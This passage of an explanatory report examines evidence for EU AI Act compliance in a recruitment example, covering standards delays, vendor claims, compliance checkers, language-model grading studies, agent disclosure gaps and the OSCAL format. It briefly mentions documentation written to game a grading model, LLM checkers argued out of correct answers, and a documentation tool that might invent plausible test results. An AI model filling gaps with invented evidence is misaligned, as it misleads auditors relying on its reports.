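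CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines, but the Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning any common specifications. It wanted to keep supporting their joint committee, JTC 21, and would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. Waiting for the committee has advantages, because its members include people who build AI systems, and a competing text could divert them from finishing their own. But if the Commission rejects a standard in the autumn of 2027, it will have only weeks to write a replacement before the rules apply.

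In October 2026 the Commission also proposed reforms to speed up European standard-setting in general and give smaller companies a larger role, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Parliament and Council would have to agree on any change to the law, so the reforms are unlikely to help with standards that vendors need by December 2027.

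In the meantime, the Commission has suggested that it could fill the gaps with guidance. The software company might learn from that guidance how to choose a threshold for misdirected emails, but following it would not create a presumption of conformity.

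## Can compliance software produce the evidence?

The software company and the employer can start collecting evidence before the standards are ready, and many vendors offer to do it for them. The directory Agent Security Index listed 102 products for securing AI agents on 20 November 2026, up from 83 on 24 October. Its entries are checked against the vendors' own websites, so a listing does not show that a product works. Other vendors sell general compliance software, such as registers of AI systems.

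These products differ in the duties they can help with:

| Product | What it could evidence in the example | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Registers and questionnaires | The employer named its overseers and informed its workers on a certain date (Article 26) | Whether the answers are true, or the overseers pay attention |
| Trace recorders | Which files the system opened and which emails it sent (Articles 12 and 26(6)) | Emails that bypassed the recorder |
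| Gateways that block tool calls | The approval rule was on and stopped unapproved rejections (Articles 9(5) and 26(1)) | Whether the recruiter read the draft, or the ranking was fair |
| Test suites | A certain version met a threshold set in advance (Article 9(6)–(8)) | Hazards for which nobody wrote a test |
| Tools that draft or grade documents | The technical documentation has an entry for every point in Annex IV (Article 11) | Whether the product matches its description |

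Even a detailed checklist leaves the hard work to people. The one in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes questions for the provider about its accuracy threshold and whether a recruiter can understand the accuracy figures. Software can store both answers and remind someone to update them, but a person has to choose the threshold and show the figures to a recruiter.

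### Where software does better than people

In the October example, 3 of 412 rejections had no recorded approval. An auditor who checks 25 of the 412 by hand has a 17% chance of picking at least one of the three. A program that compares the mail server's list with the approval log checks all 412 and finds all three. It can run every night, so the employer would learn of the first unapproved email the next morning instead of at the annual audit.

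Continuous collection also keeps the evidence current. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) describes teams that write their compliance reports separately from the code, so the evidence is six months old when an auditor asks for it. Software that records the model release and test results with each new version avoids this delay, but someone still has to look at the results. Anthropic's logs contained the false police tip for 72 days before anyone noticed it.

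Savings from compliance software could matter most to small companies. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that assessing one system's compliance can take two and a half days and cost €7,500. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues cite savings of 40–70% from compliance software, but nobody has measured the savings under the AI Act's high-risk rules.

A small employer may not have to pay for a licence. Of the 12 audit and logging tools in Agent Security Index's *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026), 9 were open source or had an open-source edition. Someone still has to install and maintain them. Commercial alternatives are difficult to compare because, of the 62 products in the directory that were not purely open source, 38 had no public price.

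### Three vendors' claims

Openlayer, which sells testing and monitoring software, claims in *EU AI Act risk management system requirements* (2026) that its product "automates Article 9 compliance". The product runs more than 100 tests for problems such as bias, invented facts, prompt injection and leaks of personal data, "with no manual configuration required". These tests could produce useful evidence for Article 9(6) to (8). But a test that needs no configuration cannot take into account that the recruitment system confuses applicants who share a name, or that the company tolerates one misdirected rejection in 4,000. The company has to identify that hazard, set the threshold and judge the remaining risk, which is most of what Article 9 requires.

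Openlayer also tells readers that "if you deploy a high-risk AI system, you must build" the risk management system. That duty falls on providers, as later passages correctly say. Openlayer may mean "release" by "deploy", as developers often do, but an employer using such a system could conclude that Article 9 applies to it, buy a test suite, and neglect the training and monitoring that Article 26 does require. The page also gives the wrong maximum fine for breaches of the high-risk rules. Its figure of €30 million or 6% of turnover comes from the Commission's 2021 proposal, while the Act sets the maximum at €15 million or 3%.

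SupraWall sells a gateway that can block tool calls or hold them for approval. In SupraWall's *Article 9: Risk Management*, it correctly assigns the duty to providers, but calls its rules, logs and dashboard "a ready-made Article 9 risk management system". It lists five categories of risk for agents:

- unauthorised tool calls
- leaks of data
- excessive spending
- prompt injection
- breaches of other laws

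Excessive spending mainly harms the company that runs the agent, whereas Article 9 concerns risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. SupraWall mentions discriminatory decisions under fundamental rights, but its control for them is a list of blocked tools, which would not catch a biased shortlist.

The page also includes a template for documenting residual risk, with an example in which the vendor has already rated the risk of new prompt injection attacks as "LOW" because such attacks "cannot bypass" human approval. In the Novak case, the recruiter approved the email and it still went to the wrong woman. A company that copied the template would record a judgement that nobody there had made.

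Aguardic, which sells software that enforces rules while an agent runs, argues in *The EU AI Act Was Written for Models* (2026) that organisations deploying agents must "build the runtime compliance layer themselves" until official guidance arrives. For the recruitment system, the Act gives most of that work to the provider. The advice fits better when an employer turns a general assistant into a recruitment system and so becomes the provider.

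Aguardic's list of evidence is sensible. It includes approval logs with names and times, records of blocked calls, and statistics on how the agent treats different groups. Aguardic also warns that a stop button is of little use once an email has been sent. But it says auditors "will accept" this evidence, and nobody can know that until the high-risk rules apply and the standards on logging and oversight exist.

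### Programs that check compliance

A company may first turn to a free online checker. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them and ran six fictional systems, including one that screens CVs, through the eight that use questionnaires. All eight gave a risk level and a list of obligations, but only four stated in their reports whether the user was a provider or a deployer.

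| Part of the Act | Checkers that covered it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 10 |
| High-risk classification (Article 6) | 10 |
| Risk management (Article 9) | 5 |
| Deployers' duties (Article 26) | 5 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | 3 |

The European Commission's own checker covered neither Article 9 nor Article 26 in the version that Tao and colleagues examined. This is partly because many checkers are designed only to classify a system. A more general weakness is that none of the 12 checkers tested whether a user's answers were complete or consistent.

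Checkers that use a language model had further problems. One checker classified a system as prohibited when the checker ran on GPT-4o but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, the first classification was wrong and changed to the correct one after the user objected. A company could argue a checker out of a correct answer in the same way, so an auditor who receives only the final report should ask for the whole conversation.

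### Can a language model grade the documentation?

Marino and colleagues tested whether language models could judge technical documentation as lawyers do. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems, 15 of them for hiring, and steered about two-thirds towards describing violations of the Act. Each excerpt concerned one article, such as Article 9 on risk management or Article 12 on logging. Three people with legal training rated how likely each system was to comply, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ten models then rated the same excerpts.

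The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and counts large disagreements more heavily. Scores ranged from 0.624 for o3 mini to 0.863 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's ratings were within one point of the median expert's on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The most worrying errors were lenient ones. o3 mini rated 54.2% of excerpts higher than the median expert did, and only 1.7% lower. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient but worsened its agreement with the experts.

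These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well agree with experts more closely. But the experts agreed only moderately with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651, where 1 is again perfect agreement. Their ratings of one excerpt, on risk management in credit scoring, were 1, 5 and 5. A model cannot match all three, and until courts or standards settle such questions, nobody can say for certain which rating is right.

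The documents in the test also had no actual system behind them. Even a model that made no reading errors could confirm only that the software company describes an approval gate, not that the gate exists. Marino and colleagues add that developers could write their documentation to get a better grade from the model that assesses it.

Two later studies tested assistants that answer questions about the Act. Sillberg, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *TESSA*, built an assistant for small companies and compared it with ordinary ChatGPT on 100 questions. AI-assisted grading found that 90% of the assistant's answers and 83% of ChatGPT's matched the expected ones. When a lawyer reviewed the grades, the figures fell to 71% and 70%, which erased nearly all of the specialised assistant's advantage. A vendor's accuracy figure therefore means little unless a person has checked the grading. Both systems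 also gave very consistent answers when asked again, so repeating a question is a poor way to find mistakes.

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) compares five specialised assistants with three general-purpose systems on 110 questions. Only two of the five beat all three general-purpose systems on overall score, which also rewards speed and brevity. The most accurate specialised assistant answered 90.3% of questions fully correctly, against 89.4% for GPT-5.5 with a simple search of the Act's text. When a simulated user challenged the answers, GPT-5.5 with that search led by 89.1% to 87.0%.

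One of the hardest questions concerned a company that licenses an AI system, adapts it and uses it under its own brand. The expected answer included the duties of both providers and deployers, but in 39 of 48 judgements the answers left out at least part of what was expected. An employer that rebrands a recruitment system and relies on such answers could overlook some of its obligations.

The answer key is also open to dispute. For the question of whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk, it counted only a clear "no" as correct. The assistants failed 45 of 48 judgements on this question, often because they answered "not necessarily". That answer is arguably better, because a system that profiles people remains high-risk even if its task is procedural.

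Classification errors matter because every later duty depends on the classification. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a language model with access to reference texts recognised 88% of the high-risk scenarios. A company whose high-risk system is missed in this way might never start a risk management file.

### What agent developers do not publish

Software can collect only the evidence that suppliers release. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys the public information available on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. It excludes products built for a single field, such as dedicated recruitment systems, but includes general business agents that an employer could configure for recruitment.

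| Finding | Count |
|---|---|
| Safety fields with no public information | 135 of 240 |
| The same, for business agents only | 69 of 104 |
| Agents with no published internal safety results | 25 of 30 |
| Agents with no information on third-party testing | 23 of 30 |
| Agents with a safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 of 30 |

One of the index's case studies gives the last figure as two. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four developers made substantive comments.

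A developer that leaves a field empty may still have done testing, and may share the results with customers in confidence or with an authority on request. Some published entries have too little detail to be useful. HubSpot, for example, reports that a security firm tried to break into its agents, but not what methods the firm used or what it found.

If a company builds a recruitment system on such an agent, its documentation tool would have no results to enter for the supplier's tests. The tool should leave that entry blank. A tool based on a language model might fill it with plausible text, which would be worse because an auditor might not notice that the results are missing. The company can get them only by asking the supplier, ideally before signing the contract.

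### OSCAL, a common format for evidence

Even complete evidence is hard to use if every product stores it differently. NIST, the US standards institute, addresses this problem in cybersecurity with the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). OSCAL is a set of file formats for listing security controls, selecting those that apply, describing how a system implements them, planning the checks, recording the results and tracking repairs. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, requires it.

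Cilla Ugarte and colleagues adapted OSCAL to the AI Act by adding 16 properties, including the metric, the threshold, the reason for the threshold and the risk that the control addresses. One of the researchers founded the company that develops the accompanying software. The additions suit Article 9 well because an auditor could trace a failed check to the related risk and see why the audited company chose the threshold.

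The software was tested on a credit scoring model and a medical imaging system. In the credit data, the rate of favourable outcomes for one age group was 0.286 times that of another, below the minimum of 0.50. The software recorded the failure and automatically opened a repair item.

The files in the same test passed NIST's automatic validation, which checks their structure but not whether the contents are right, so an auditor cannot rely on the format alone. The results give the corresponding ratio for men and women as 0.818, which passes the threshold of 0.80, but the breakdown by sex gives 0.787, which would fail. The two figures may come from different parts of the data, which an auditor would have to check. The study also places medical imaging under Annex III, although medical devices come under Annex I.

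Neither test involved a language model or an agent. For the recruitment system's approval rule, an entry using the proposed properties might look like this:

| Property | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Metric | Rejections on the mail server without an earlier approval of the same draft |
| Operator and threshold | Equal to 0 |
| Reason for the threshold | The instructions for use require approval of every rejection |
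| Phase and evaluation window | Monitoring, every day |
| Enforcement | Block |
| Linked risk | Rejection of the wrong applicant |

The software company could send this file to every customer, and each employer's software could return the results in the same format. The employer's file for October would list three rejections and a failed control.

The existing software still lacks several features needed to produce this evidence. It checks data and models before sale, and Cilla Ugarte and colleagues describe a version for live systems only as a hypothetical addition. Its library has 104 metrics for matters such as fairness and data quality, but checking the approval rule would require a function that reads events in order and compares them with the mail server's list. Each result would also need a link to the underlying trace, the exact system version and, for tests, the number of independent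 cases and errors.

Vendors would also have to agree on what each metric means. If one vendor counts emails as approved when the recruiter approves fifty drafts with one click, and another requires a click for each draft, their results would not be comparable even though their files share a format. European authorities would then have to accept the format. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues acknowledge that this is a policy decision that software cannot make.
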